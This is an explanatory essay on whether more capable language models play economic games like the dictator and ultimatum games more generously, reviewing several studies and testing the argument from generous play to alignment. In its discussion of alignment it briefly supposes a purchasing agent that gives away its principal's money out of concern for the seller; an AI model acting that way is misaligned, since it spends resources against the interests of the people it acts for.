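# Whether more capable language models behave more pro-socially in economic games, and what this shows about alignment

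## The games and the argument from generous play to alignment

Economic games are short exercises with fixed rules in which people divide a sum of money or decide whether to cooperate. Researchers have run them since the 1950s to find out how far people depart from self-interest. More recently, they have run the same games with large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and compared the models' choices with those of human subjects. Some of the models' choices look generous, such as offering half of a sum the model could have kept or cooperating with a partner who is free to exploit it.

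If larger and newer models give more and cooperate more in economic games, then perhaps models become better behaved as they become more capable, and alignment gets easier with time. Alignment here means that a model reliably pursues what its principals (the people or organisations it acts for) intend, within limits that protect other people. Prosocial behaviour means a choice that benefits others, especially one that leaves the chooser worse off. The inference from prosocial play to alignment takes several steps, which are easier to see once the games are clear.

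### Five games

For each game, economists can work out a selfish prediction, which is what a player would do if she cared only about her own payoff and expected the other players to care only about theirs.

The dictator game is the simplest. One player, the dictator, receives $10, decides how much to give a second player, who has no say, and keeps the rest. A selfish dictator would give nothing. Most experimenters make the game one-shot, so the two play only once and no later reward or punishment can follow. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023) points out that if the dictator understands this and still gives, she is probably motivated by something other than self-interest.

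The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer suggests a split of $10, say $6 for herself and $4 for the responder. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed amount; if he refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer. If the proposer also cares only about money and expects this, she offers the smallest amount the rules allow. Real responders tend to refuse offers that look unfair, so a proposer may make a large offer just to avoid a refusal.

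In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more points by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). Economists call such a choice a dominant strategy. Two selfish players therefore both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A game in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate is called a social dilemma.

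The public goods game is a social dilemma for a group. Four players get $10 each and can put any part of it into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. Each player gets back only 50 cents for every dollar she contributes, so a selfish player is predicted to contribute nothing. If all four do this, they each end with $10, but they would each end with $20 if they all contributed everything. Each player is tempted to hold back because one who keeps her $10 while the other three contribute all of theirs ends with $25.

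In the trust game, a sender has $10 and may pass any part of it to a receiver. The experimenter triples whatever she sends, and the receiver then returns as much as he likes. If she sends $5, he gets $15, and if he returns $6, she ends with $11 and he ends with $9. A selfish receiver returns nothing, and a sender who expects that sends nothing. The two roles test different things, because sending depends partly on what the sender expects to get back, whereas a receiver in a one-shot game has nothing to gain by returning money.

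### What people do

Human subjects depart from the selfish prediction in all five games. The standard reference for the dictator game, *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011), is a meta-analysis that pools more than a hundred experiments from 25 years. In these experiments, 64% of dictators gave something, and the average gift was 28.3% of the sum. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) cites meta-analyses of the ultimatum game, where an even split is the most common offer. The remaining figures in the table come from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which takes them from earlier human research as a benchmark for 25 language models.

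| Game | What experimenters measure | Selfish prediction | Human average | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Share given | 0% | 28.3% | Engel |
| Ultimatum | Share offered | Close to 0% | Slightly above 40% | Araujo and Uhlig |
| Prisoner's dilemma, one-shot | Rate of cooperation | 0% | About 37% | Affonso |
| Public goods | Share contributed | 0% | 37.7% | Affonso |
| Trust | Share sent; share of the tripled sum returned | 0%; 0% | About 50%; about 37% | Affonso |

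The trust figures imply that trusting roughly pays for itself, since a return of 37% on a tripled dollar is $1.11.

Results vary a good deal around these averages, so anyone who calls a model "more generous than people" should specify which people and which game. The prisoner's dilemma is the best example. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, pooled 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants and concluded that in one-shot games the risk of cooperating alone explains cooperation rates better than the temptation to exploit a cooperator. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed her data using only the games in which mutual cooperation yields the largest total payoff, and found no significant effect of risk or temptation. In their own experiments, people cooperated more when mutual cooperation paid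 much better than mutual defection.

Across the eight games in their two main studies, cooperation ranged from 28% to 64%, depending on the payoffs and on who was playing. The game with payoffs closest in proportion to the 3, 1, 5 and 0 above paid each player 500 for mutual cooperation and 200 for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 800 and the cooperator got 20. Students at Nottingham cooperated 38% of the time in this game, and two groups of online workers cooperated 40% and 53% of the time. So 37% is a reasonable estimate for students facing these payoffs, but it is low for some other groups.

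Whether the players will meet again matters at least as much. The human subjects in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) cooperated in 56.1% of decisions when they kept the same partner and in 28.5% when the experimenters shuffled partners. Most of the language models in that study showed no such drop. Many studies of models use repeated games with an announced last round, where selfish players are still predicted to defect in every round. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect in it. Since they will defect then whatever happens earlier, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People do not play this way, though Affonso notes that their cooperation declines, typically to between 10% and 20% in the final round.

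Average offers in the dictator and ultimatum games also vary between societies. *Social preferences across different populations* reports higher offers in both games where market integration is higher, but cites Engel's contrasting finding that dictators in less developed countries give more. The options available to dictators may also affect how much they give. In some experiments, they can take money from the other player as well as give it. Engel found no significant effect of that option, but a later re-analysis by Zhang and Ortmann, listed in FORRT's catalogue of replications under *Dictator games*, found a significant one and otherwise confirmed his results.

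### How a model plays

A language model plays by answering a written prompt. In Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, the prompt describes the payoffs in words, gives the number of rounds, lists both players' previous choices, and asks for the next one. Affonso labels the options with neutral letters such as J and F instead of "cooperate" and "defect", and randomizes the letters and their order, so that an answer cannot depend on a loaded word or a habit of picking the first option. The opponent is another model or a fixed rule such as "tit for tat", which repeats the other player's last move.

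Araujo and Uhlig use plainer prompts for the ultimatum game. In one, they tell the model that it has $10 to distribute between itself and a person, explain what happens if the person declines, and ask how much it proposes and why. Other versions replace the person with another AI, or have a human user ask for advice on what to offer. The sum ranges from $10 to $10,000. The model must give, in a set format, a short rationale, an amount to keep and an amount to hand over. They discard answers in which the two amounts do not add up to the total.

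A model picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Researchers therefore repeat each prompt many times. Araujo and Uhlig ran each combination of model, sum and players 50 times, starting fresh each time so that no answer could influence the next. They had begun with 100 repetitions but halved the number because the answers varied so little. Affonso ran five trials for each pairing of 16 mostly cheaper models but only one per pairing for the nine most advanced, and lists this as a limitation.

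Researchers who call a model's play human-like may mean that its average is close to the human average, or that its whole distribution of answers is close to the human distribution. The human average of 28% in the dictator game combines people who give nothing with others who give half. A model asked fifty times could give 28% every time, which would match the human mean but resemble hardly any individual person.

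A model doesn't stand to gain or lose money as a paid subject does. The dollars in the prompt are imaginary, and in many games the payoffs are only points. In their first main study, Gächter and colleagues paid online workers about $5 on average, depending on what the workers and their partners chose. The workers also had to correctly answer eight questions about the payoffs of each game before choosing. Most prompts don't include such a quiz for the model.

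Some researchers present the games as stories. For example, Chan and colleagues describe a wealthy man who wants to help an old friend in financial trouble, and let the model choose between a generous, an equal and a stingy split. Stories are closer to what users ask of a model, but they make it harder to know which game the model is playing. When the team had people and a language model judge whether scenarios fitted their intended game, the rate of false approvals reached 85% for the prisoner's dilemma. The team also changed the ultimatum game so that only the responder lost her share after a refusal, because they could not find convincing reasons for the proposer to lose hers as well. Two studies that report on "the ultimatum game" may therefore have tested different incentives.

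### What makes a model more capable

Capability is how well a model performs tasks. No single number captures it, and studies use four stand-ins.

Parameter count is the number of adjustable values inside a model, usually in the billions, and developers of commercial models often keep it secret. Using release date as a measure assumes that newer models are better. A benchmark score is a model's result on a standard test, such as a set of mathematics or programming problems. It comes closest to the definition, but only for the kind of task in the test. The amount of reasoning is how much intermediate working a model writes before it answers. Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of such steps, and some developers offer the same model with this switched on or off, which allows a fairly clean comparison.

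Size, release date and room to reason are all stand-ins for capability, but they can rank the same models differently. Among the six models in Araujo and Uhlig, the largest of known size is Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters. The most recent is OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, whose size is not public. A DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters had the most room to reason, with up to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, compared with 200 for the others. Which of the three counts as the most capable depends on the stand-in used, and any conclusion about how more capable models behave may depend on it too.

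Models also differ in their post-training, which none of the four measures. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The result, called a base model, continues text and won't necessarily answer a question. Given the rules of the dictator game, it might produce another exam problem or a paragraph of an economics paper. All training after that point is post-training. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the second model. Anthropic, which develops Claude, also trains on written principles, a method it calls constitutional AI.

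A model acquires most of its social behavior in post-training, so post-training could plausibly change how much a model gives in a game without making it any better at mathematics. Post-training also overlaps with the stand-ins for capability, because newer models have usually had newer post-training, and the training that produces a reasoning model is itself a form of post-training.

### The argument in five premises

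The inference from generous play to alignment needs all of the following:

1. More capable models play more prosocially.
2. Their greater capability is the cause.
3. The way a model plays expresses a stable preference for outcomes that are good for others.
4. That preference carries over from games to real tasks.
5. A preference of this kind is what alignment requires.

The premises about preference, real tasks and alignment would alone support the modest conclusion that a model which plays generously today is aligned to that extent. The more ambitious claim, that future models will be better aligned because they will be more capable, depends on the other two premises, about the trend and its cause.

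The claim that more capable models play more prosocially is about a correlation, so it is false if giving and cooperation stay flat or fall as capability rises. Whether it holds can depend on the proxy used for capability, on the models tested, and on whether the game is, for example, the dictator game or the prisoner's dilemma. In an early study of models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family and UnifiedQA, Chan and colleagues found that larger instruction-tuned models chose more cooperative-looking actions, while size made little difference in the others. Those models are now several generations old. Being more prosocial also differs from being more human-like, since a model that went from giving 28% in the dictator game to giving everything would become more prosocial but less human-like.

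Capability and prosocial play could be correlated without capability being the cause. Suppose a developer rewarded politeness more heavily with each new release. Its models would grow more generous over time, and they would also get better at mathematics, for unrelated reasons. The causal premise is that raising capability while holding post-training fixed would also raise prosocial play. If the rise disappears under that condition, the premise is false, and a developer could reverse the trend at any time by changing its post-training.

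The claim that play expresses a preference borrows an idea from economics, that a person's choices reveal how she ranks outcomes. Affonso, for example, writes of a model's "revealed-preference dispositions." The premise is fairly demanding, because it implies that choices should follow the payoffs and should not shift when someone rewords the prompt, renames the options or tells a different story around the same numbers. If they do shift, the experimenter has measured a reaction to a prompt. The premise would also be false if the model merely reproduced results from the many published experiments in its training text. Araujo and Uhlig call this possibility "Parrot Mode" and, judging by the models' written rationales, think it plays little or no role.

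Even if the preference is stable across every version of every game, it might not extend beyond the laboratory. Companies have begun to use models as agents that buy goods, negotiate contracts and settle disputes. The fourth premise is that a model that shares an imaginary $10 will also deal fairly with the other side in such work, over long tasks and with real money. This premise is false if play in the games fails to predict conduct in the tasks. Affonso lists transfer to natural-language dealings with real economic stakes as something still to test.

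The last premise is about what alignment is, and experiments alone cannot settle it. Literally, "requires" means that an aligned model would have the preference, but a model could have it and still be badly aligned in other ways. The argument therefore also needs the converse, that a model with the preference must be aligned, or at least much closer to it. Either claim could be false. A purchasing agent might give away its principal's money out of concern for the seller, and Araujo and Uhlig have something like this in mind when they describe very generous models as poor delegates for a profit-maximising firm. Another model might have no concern for others' payoffs and bargain as hard as its principal asked, yet strictly obey the law and its instructions. Whether either model counts as aligned depends on how one weighs loyalty to the principal against the interests of everyone else, and accounts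 of alignment differ on this.

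## Generous, human-like and strategic offers

Whether more capable models play more prosocially depends partly on what counts as prosocial. A model that offers 68% of the money in the ultimatum game is less selfish than one that offers 44%, but the 44% offer is more human-like and, if fair means equal, fairer. Researchers using different measures can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same offers.

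An offer also doesn't reveal the proposer's motive, since even a selfish proposer may offer a lot to avoid a refusal.

### What a dislike of inequality predicts

In 1999, the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a formula for players who care about fairness. They assumed that such a player values her own money, dislikes being behind the other player, and may also dislike being ahead. For two players, the formula is:

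utility = own payoff − α × (amount she is behind) − β × (amount she is ahead)

A player can't be behind and ahead at once, so at most one of the two penalties applies. The number α (alpha) measures envy, and β (beta) measures something like guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1, and that α is at least as large as β, because people generally mind being behind more than being ahead. For a selfish player, both numbers are 0.

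A responder with an envy parameter of 1 would refuse an offer of $3 out of $10. If she accepted, she would get $3 but be $4 behind the proposer, so her utility would be 3 − 4 = −1. If she refused, both players would get nothing and her utility would be 0. She would accept an offer of $4, because she would be only $2 behind and her utility would be 4 − 2 = 2. Her break-even point is one third of the money, where the amount she gets equals the amount she is behind.

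More generally, a responder who gets a share s below one half is behind by 1 − 2s. She accepts if s > α(1 − 2s), or equivalently if s > α/(1 + 2α). This threshold is 20% when α is one third and 30% when α is 0.75. It approaches 50% as α grows but never reaches it, so even a very envious responder accepts an equal split.

Suppose a wholly selfish proposer knows that her responder's envy parameter is 1. She offers just over one third of the money. If she plays the dictator game with the same person, she gives nothing. She made the ultimatum offer only because the responder could veto it, though someone who saw only that offer might think her moderately fair. If she didn't know how envious the responder was, she might offer close to half, again only to avoid a veto.

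Each dollar a proposer gives away costs her a dollar but narrows the gap between the players by two. If β, the strength of her guilt about being ahead, is above one half, she therefore offers half in both games. If β is below one half, she gives nothing as a dictator and offers only enough to avoid rejection in the ultimatum game. The difference between a player's ultimatum offer and her dictator gift is thus an estimate of how much of the offer is due to the threat of refusal.

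The formula has two other implications that matter for language models. A proposer never offers more than half, since she would then get less than from an even split and less than the responder. She also never offers less in the ultimatum game than she would give in the dictator game, because the responder's power to reject can only give her a reason to offer more.

Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that the formula predicts dictators will give either nothing or half, whereas in one experiment they cite, about 60% gave something in between. They point out that one can fix this by assuming that a player's discomfort grows faster as her lead widens. She then gives until the remaining lead bothers her too little to give more. Both implications survive this change. Human averages are also consistent with a mixture of motives. Dictators give about 28% and proposers offer slightly above 40%, so roughly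 two thirds of the typical offer would seem to remain if the responder could not veto it. This is only a rough estimate, because the two averages come from different experiments.

### Six models in the ultimatum game

Araujo and Uhlig tested four sums from $10 to $10,000, with the model proposing for itself or advising a person, and with an AI or a person as the responder. They also asked each model for the lowest share it would accept as a responder or advise a person to accept. The table gives averages over all these conditions. The distance from human play is the difference from an assumed human average of 40%.

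| Model | Average offer | Distance from an equal split (points) | Distance from the human average (points) | Lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 67.9% | 17.9 | 27.9 | 36.3% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 62.3% | 12.3 | 22.3 | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 44.1% | 5.9 | 4.1 | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled), 32 billion | 33.1% | 16.9 | 6.9 | 16.5% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 23.2% | 26.8 | 16.8 | 11.8% |
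| GPT-5 mini, size not public | 7.5% | 42.5 | 32.5 | 0.2% |

The larger Llama is more human-like than the smaller one but less generous, so whether it improved depends on the measure. The two Llamas also come from different releases, so size may not be the only reason they differ. GPT-5 mini is neither human-like nor generous. Mistral's offers are closer to an equal split than DeepSeek's but further from what people offer.

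The larger Llama's human-like average offer of 44% results from mixing two very different kinds of offer. Using a regression, Araujo and Uhlig estimate that when the model splits $10 with another AI, it gives away about 92% if it plays for itself and about 20% if it advises a person. In a second regression, which allows the effect of advising to depend on who the responder is, the estimates are about 102% and 10%. An offer above 100% is impossible, and Araujo and Uhlig take it to mean that the model gives away practically everything. In both regressions, the model's offers are far from human play in both roles.

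Three other models also offered less when they advised a person than when they played for themselves. The drop was 13 percentage points for DeepSeek, 10 for GPT-5 mini and 5 for the smaller Llama. Gemma and Mistral showed no clear difference.

Offers also depended on whether the responder was a person or another AI. DeepSeek offered people 27 points more than it offered another AI, the smaller Llama 13 points more, and GPT-5 mini and Mistral about 7 points more each. Gemma offered people 24 points less, and the larger Llama showed no clear difference. *Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026), a follow-up study of five consumer chatbots, also reports higher offers to people.

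Higher offers to people may be strategic rather than kind. People are known for rejecting low offers, so a proposer who cares only about money should offer them more than she would offer a machine that accepts anything. But Ozkes and Hanaki (2024) report in *Ultimatum bargaining* that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, although they were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a human. A model that offers 40% to people and 15% to AIs would therefore make human-like offers to people, but it would not respond to the type of opponent as people do.

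The effect of the sum's size is harder to explain. Four of the six models offered a smaller share as the sum grew, which neither selfishness nor Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts. A selfish player would offer almost nothing whether the sum was $10 or $10,000, and the formula predicts the same percentages at every stake because multiplying all payoffs by a thousand also multiplies the penalties by a thousand. The smaller Llama changed most, from about 83% of $10 to about 44% of $10,000 on Araujo and Uhlig's estimates, so it would count as extraordinarily generous in an experiment with small sums and as quite human-like in one with large sums. The larger Llama's offer fell by about 9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the sum, and DeepSeek's and Mistral's fell by about 5. GPT-5 mini's didn't change, and Gemma's rose from about 15% to 32%.

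These differences are mostly systematic. For four of the models, the sum and the identities of the players together account for 84% to 94% of the variation in offers, but they account for only 29% for GPT-5 mini and 14% for Mistral. Someone who knows the conditions can therefore predict most of these offers well, but the offers don't reflect one fixed attitude towards the other player's money.

### Are offers above half altruistic?

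Human proposers almost never offer more than half. Araujo and Uhlig call such offers by language models the "altruistic mode". In their working paper, they suggest that the cause is training that makes models too polite, but they did not test this by comparing models with and without that training.

The models' rationales suggest a different motive. Many of them treat a refusal as the main danger and recommend giving up money to avoid it. For example, when Mistral advised a person splitting $10 with an AI, one of its answers was to keep $1 and offer $9 to make a non-zero payoff more likely. Even when the rationales use the word "fair", they mostly present fairness as a way to get an offer accepted.

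The third result in Araujo and Uhlig's earlier abstract was that proposers give up a large share of the money they could have earned. In the revised abstract, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, they instead report that the models' reasoning is "puzzling to a human observer" because the altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk."

An offer of $9 out of $10 is puzzling because offering half already removes nearly all the risk of refusal. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, every responder accepts half, however envious she is. Raising the offer from $5 to $9 costs the proposer $4 and barely reduces the risk further. Wanting the responder to have more money would be a good reason to offer $9, but fear of refusal alone would be a good reason only if the proposer expected the responder to turn down an equal split.

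The rationale may also have little to do with how the model arrived at its offer. Araujo and Uhlig warn that a rationale doesn't reliably show that coherent optimisation produced the offer, and some rationales contain plain mistakes. In several, the game is described as zero-sum, although both players get nothing if the offer is refused. In others, the offer is justified by tit for tat, although the game is played only once. So the rationales are decent evidence against calling these offers altruistic, but weaker evidence that the models were sensibly protecting themselves.

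The responder results make fear of rejection seem an even stranger explanation for the offers. All six models offered more on average than the lowest share they found acceptable. The larger Llama, for example, would accept as little as 10% on average. If it expected other AIs to think as it does, it could offer them little more than that and still expect them to accept.

Araujo and Uhlig use a similar comparison to estimate how much money the proposers gave up. They assume that a person refuses anything below 25%, and that an AI refuses anything below the average threshold of the model making the offer. When the larger Llama plays for itself against another AI, it gives up 96% of what it could earn. But a refused offer counts as earning nothing, so a proposer can also lose money by offering too little. When GPT-5 mini advises a person, it recommends offering almost nothing, yet it gives up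 more than 90% because the assumed responder would refuse those offers. A large loss therefore isn't evidence of generosity unless the responder would have accepted the offer.

Taking away the responder's veto, which turns the ultimatum game into the dictator game, would show more directly how much of an offer comes from fear of refusal. Araujo and Uhlig did not run the dictator game.

### What happens without the veto

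In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) had ten models play both games. They copied the instructions from an ultimatum experiment that Andersen and colleagues had run in villages in Northeast India, where modest research budgets could pay for very high stakes. The four sums in the original ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or roughly 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. Polachek and colleagues added a fifth sum of 200,000 rupees and told the model that it already had either no money or 493 rupees. They asked each model for an offer 150 times for every combination of game, sum and prior wealth, and allowed it to answer only with a number.

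The table below shows the average share that each model gave at the four stakes that the villagers also faced.

| Model | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 4% | 20% | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 45% | +14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 38% | +14 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 28% | +14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | +4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 37% | −2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 2% | −6 |
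| GPT-4o | 46% | 34% | −12 |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 23% | −26 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 37% | 6% | −31 |

Only five of the ten offered more when the other player could refuse. (The model names may not all be right. The identifiers in the paper's appendix for "Opus 4.1" and "GPT-5.1" are those of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.)

Opus 4.1's ultimatum offers averaged 20%, almost the same as the villagers' 19%. But they fell by about four fifths when the responder could not refuse, so most of the offer looks strategic. GPT-5.1 still gave about two thirds of its ultimatum offer in that case, which is close to the rough human estimate. DeepSeek-R1 gave nothing in nearly every dictator game, and its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee. It is the closest of the ten to the selfish prediction, although a selfish proposer who expected real people to refuse low offers might well earn more by offering more than one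 rupee.

The other five models' offers are hard to explain with any of the motives discussed so far. GPT-4 gave away nearly half when the other player could not reject the offer, but less than a quarter when a rejection would leave it with nothing. A selfish proposer would offer more when the offer could be rejected. Envy and guilt don't explain the lower offer either, because under Fehr and Schmidt's formula a veto never lowers an offer. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models fail to distinguish between a game with retaliation and one without.

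The prompts may be partly responsible. Both state that the lowest possible offer will earn the player the most money, but the ultimatum prompt first gives a fairly long argument that a sensible responder accepts any positive amount. A model may have followed that argument without considering the veto. Sonnet 4.5 is also a borderline case. It gave more as a dictator at most stakes, but at 2,000 rupees it offered 40% in the ultimatum game and gave 20% as a dictator.

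The villagers offered so little because Andersen and colleagues had deliberately worded the instructions to produce low offers, so that they could see how responders reacted. Polachek and colleagues classify GPT-4o, with an average offer of 34%, as more generous than people because they compare it with these villagers. It would be less generous than people if they used the usual human average of slightly above 40%. GPT-5.1's average offer is higher than both human averages, but only slightly higher than the usual one.

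The villagers' offers fell as the stakes rose, from 24% of 20 rupees to 12% of 20,000, although only 24 people made offers at the highest stake. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers fell at every step, starting from 6%. The other models' offers mostly went up and down. Opus 4.1 offered 23%, 37%, 8% and 14% at the four stakes, so its offers match the villagers' only on average. Kimi K1.5 offered 19% of 2,000 rupees but only 0.5% of both 200 and 20,000. These patterns are less orderly than the decline Araujo and Uhlig found in four of their six models, perhaps because the two teams used different models and very different prompts.

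Having 493 rupees beforehand did not significantly change the villagers' offers, but it lowered those of nine of the ten models, by about 15 points for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5. It is odd for a player to become less generous because she is richer, and neither selfishness nor Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts it if players compare only their earnings in the game. Small changes in wording also affected offers. For example, repeating the request to answer like a human raised Kimi's by about 30 points.

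### Refusing a low offer

Polachek and colleagues print two examples of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. One discusses offering one rupee out of 20 and the risk that the responder might reject it "out of spite." Many economists would attribute the same refusal to a concern for fairness, and both interpretations are reasonable.

A responder who turns down $3 out of $10 gives up $3 and costs the proposer $7. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a player who is behind will pay $1 to reduce the other player's payoff if the reduction is large enough. It has to be at least $2 if the player's envy parameter is 1, and at least $1.25 if it is 4.

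On the fairness reading, the responder gives up money to uphold a standard. Her refusal leaves the two players with equal payoffs, and proposers who expect refusals make better offers, including to responders who would have accepted less. Punishment can also help a group. Fehr and Schmidt discuss a public goods experiment in which players could pay to punish those who contributed little. Roughly 80% of players contributed everything, whereas most contributed close to nothing when the game was played without punishment.

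On the spite reading, the responder simply resents that someone else has more, and she is willing to make both of them poorer by refusing, which benefits nobody in a one-shot game. The formula fits this player just as well. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that it doesn't explain why the envy parameter is positive, and that the parameter could reflect a dislike of inequality or a wish to punish bad intentions. They also mention a rival theory by Levine in which people are altruistic or spiteful to different degrees.

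Experimenters can separate some of these motives. If a random device makes the low offer, a responder who wants to punish greed has nobody to punish, but one who dislikes being behind still has a reason to refuse. Experimenters can also have the same player act as dictator. Someone with a high envy parameter and no guilt would reject a bad offer as responder but give nothing as dictator, because she minds inequality only when she has less.

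Accepting a low offer is ambiguous too, because a selfish responder would accept it, and so would an altruistic one, who is glad when the other player gets more. Altruism matters as an explanation for models because *Uncovering the Fairness of AI* (Dodivers and Rafaï, 2025) found that it explained GPT-4o's choices as a dictator better than a dislike of inequality did. GPT-5 mini accepts almost anything, probably out of selfishness, since it also offers very little. Altruism would better fit the larger Llama, which accepts low offers and gives away nearly everything when it plays another AI on its own behalf.

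As a responder, the smaller Llama rejects offers below half in most conditions but accepts very small ones when it plays for itself against another AI. Mistral's minimum acceptable offer is close to half in every condition, though its answers vary a good deal. Of Araujo and Uhlig's six models, Mistral is the most prosocial responder and GPT-5 mini the least if refusals count as fairness, but the order is reversed if they count as spite.

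## Evidence that larger and newer models look less selfish

Several teams report that larger or newer models play economic games more like people. The earliest evidence comes from GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI released in several sizes from 2020 onwards, which allowed researchers to compare weaker and stronger models from one developer. Those models are now obsolete, but the idea that models play less selfishly as they improve comes largely from experiments on them.

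### The GPT-3 experiments

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) used five GPT-3 models, which they ranked by price and claimed capability, to simulate responders in the ultimatum game. They gave each model a short account in which, for example, Mr. Wagner has $10 and offers Ms. Huang $4, and had it finish a sentence beginning "Ms. Huang decides to", rather than asking what the model itself would accept. They calculated an acceptance rate for each offer from $0 to $10 using the probabilities the model gave to "accept" and "reject", averaged over 10,000 pairs of names.

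Only the most capable of the five models, text-davinci-002, reacted to the size of the offer as people do. Its simulated responders almost always accepted half or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1. Responders simulated by the two weakest models tended to accept every offer, while those simulated by the third weakest tended to refuse every offer, even the full $10. About 60% of those simulated by the second most capable model accepted $0.

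This is a clear gain in human-likeness, but it has little to do with selfishness. Accepting every offer fits the selfish prediction, but it would be odd to call the two weakest models selfish when a slightly stronger one turned down free money. More likely, the weaker models did not follow the story well enough for the amounts to affect their answers.

The task was also to predict what a named person would do, and a model can do that well regardless of how it would act itself. For example, text-davinci-002 predicted that men would accept $2 from a woman 60% of the time, but that women would accept $2 from a man only 20% of the time. It would be strange to treat this guess about men and women, which may be stereotyped, as the model's own standard of fairness.

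The stories that Chan and colleagues wrote come closer to a test of generosity, because the model has to pick an option for one of the characters. They measured how much probability each model gave to each option. Among instruction-tuned GPT-3 models, the larger ones gave more probability to an equal split in the dictator game, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and refusing stingy offers in the ultimatum game. In a fourth game, about punishing someone for breaking an agreement or doing some other harm, the larger models leaned towards a proportionate punishment over a harsh or lenient one.

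The refusals are hard to count as prosocial. In this version of the ultimatum game, the proposer keeps his share whatever the responder does. Suppose he offers her $3 out of $10. If she refuses, he still has his $7 and she has nothing, so she hasn't punished him and has widened the gap between them from $4 to $7. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, where α measures her envy, accepting is worth 3 − 4α to her and refusing is worth −7α, so she should accept however envious she is. A selfish responder would also accept, as would an altruistic one who cares about the total payoff.

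A player might refuse an unfair offer out of pride, and Chan and colleagues say they are measuring something like a sense of injured reputation. But elsewhere in the paper, they define a cooperative choice as one that maximises the players' combined welfare, and they note that this means accepting even unfair offers. By that definition, the larger models were less cooperative than the smaller ones in this game.

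The result for the prisoner's dilemma depends on low-quality scenarios. A language model wrote about three quarters of the scenarios in that part of the dataset, and the rate of false approvals for those reached 85%. If a story doesn't give each side a reason to defect, choosing the option labelled "cooperate" may require no sacrifice.

Whether the characters would meet again also made no significant difference to any model's choices in any game. The team tested prompts that described the interaction as a one-off, prompts that described it as repeating indefinitely, and prompts that did not mention repetition. People cooperate about half as often when experimenters keep changing their partners, so the larger models were no more human-like than the smaller ones in this respect.

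That leaves the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse and an equal split is plainly less selfish than a stingy one. The trend looks real here, but it isn't purely one of size. The most capable models are successive versions of text-davinci, which Chan and colleagues put in order of release. Newer versions had different training, so size and training change together among these models.

The most informative comparison is with the GPT-3 models without instruction tuning, whose choices hardly changed with size. Neither did those of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model that also comes in several sizes. Chan and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at picking up the examples of fair dealing in their training text. If that were the whole explanation, the untuned models should show the trend too, so the team concludes that instruction tuning plays a crucial part.

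They also gave the models roles. When a prompt described a game theorist who cares only about her own material interest, the largest instruction-tuned model was much less likely to split equally or cooperate, and the effect grew from one version of text-davinci to the next. Prompts describing an altruist, a wise person or a tough but fair negotiator made no significant difference. These models seem to have cooperated by default, and the more advanced versions seem to have been better at dropping that default when given a selfish role.

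Without such a request, the default was fairly hard to change. When the team had text-davinci-003 advise one of the characters in 36 conversations, its first advice was cooperative in 29. They then argued against its advice, sometimes by telling it that the other party was an enemy, and it changed its recommendation in only 12 conversations. In the punishment game, it recommended the lenient option in seven of nine conversations. The team counted that option as cooperative, but they note that leniency may not deter people from doing harm.

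### Later comparisons across developers

The economist John Horton also used GPT-3 models in a 2023 draft of *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. In the current version, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) move the GPT-3 results to an appendix and call those models "woefully out-of-date". The main text reports dictator games with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model. Each comes from a different developer, and none is compared with a smaller or older model from the same developer, so the new dictator results can't show whether capability makes models less selfish.

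Generous play can be far from human play. Horton and colleagues used games by Charness and Rabin in which the dictator chooses between two fixed divisions, such as 600 points for herself and 400 for the other player, or 300 for herself and 700 for the other. Llama looked rather selfish. The other three models tended to choose whichever option had the larger total, even in games where people were divided. In one game, 52% of the human subjects chose 400 points each although the alternative had a larger total.

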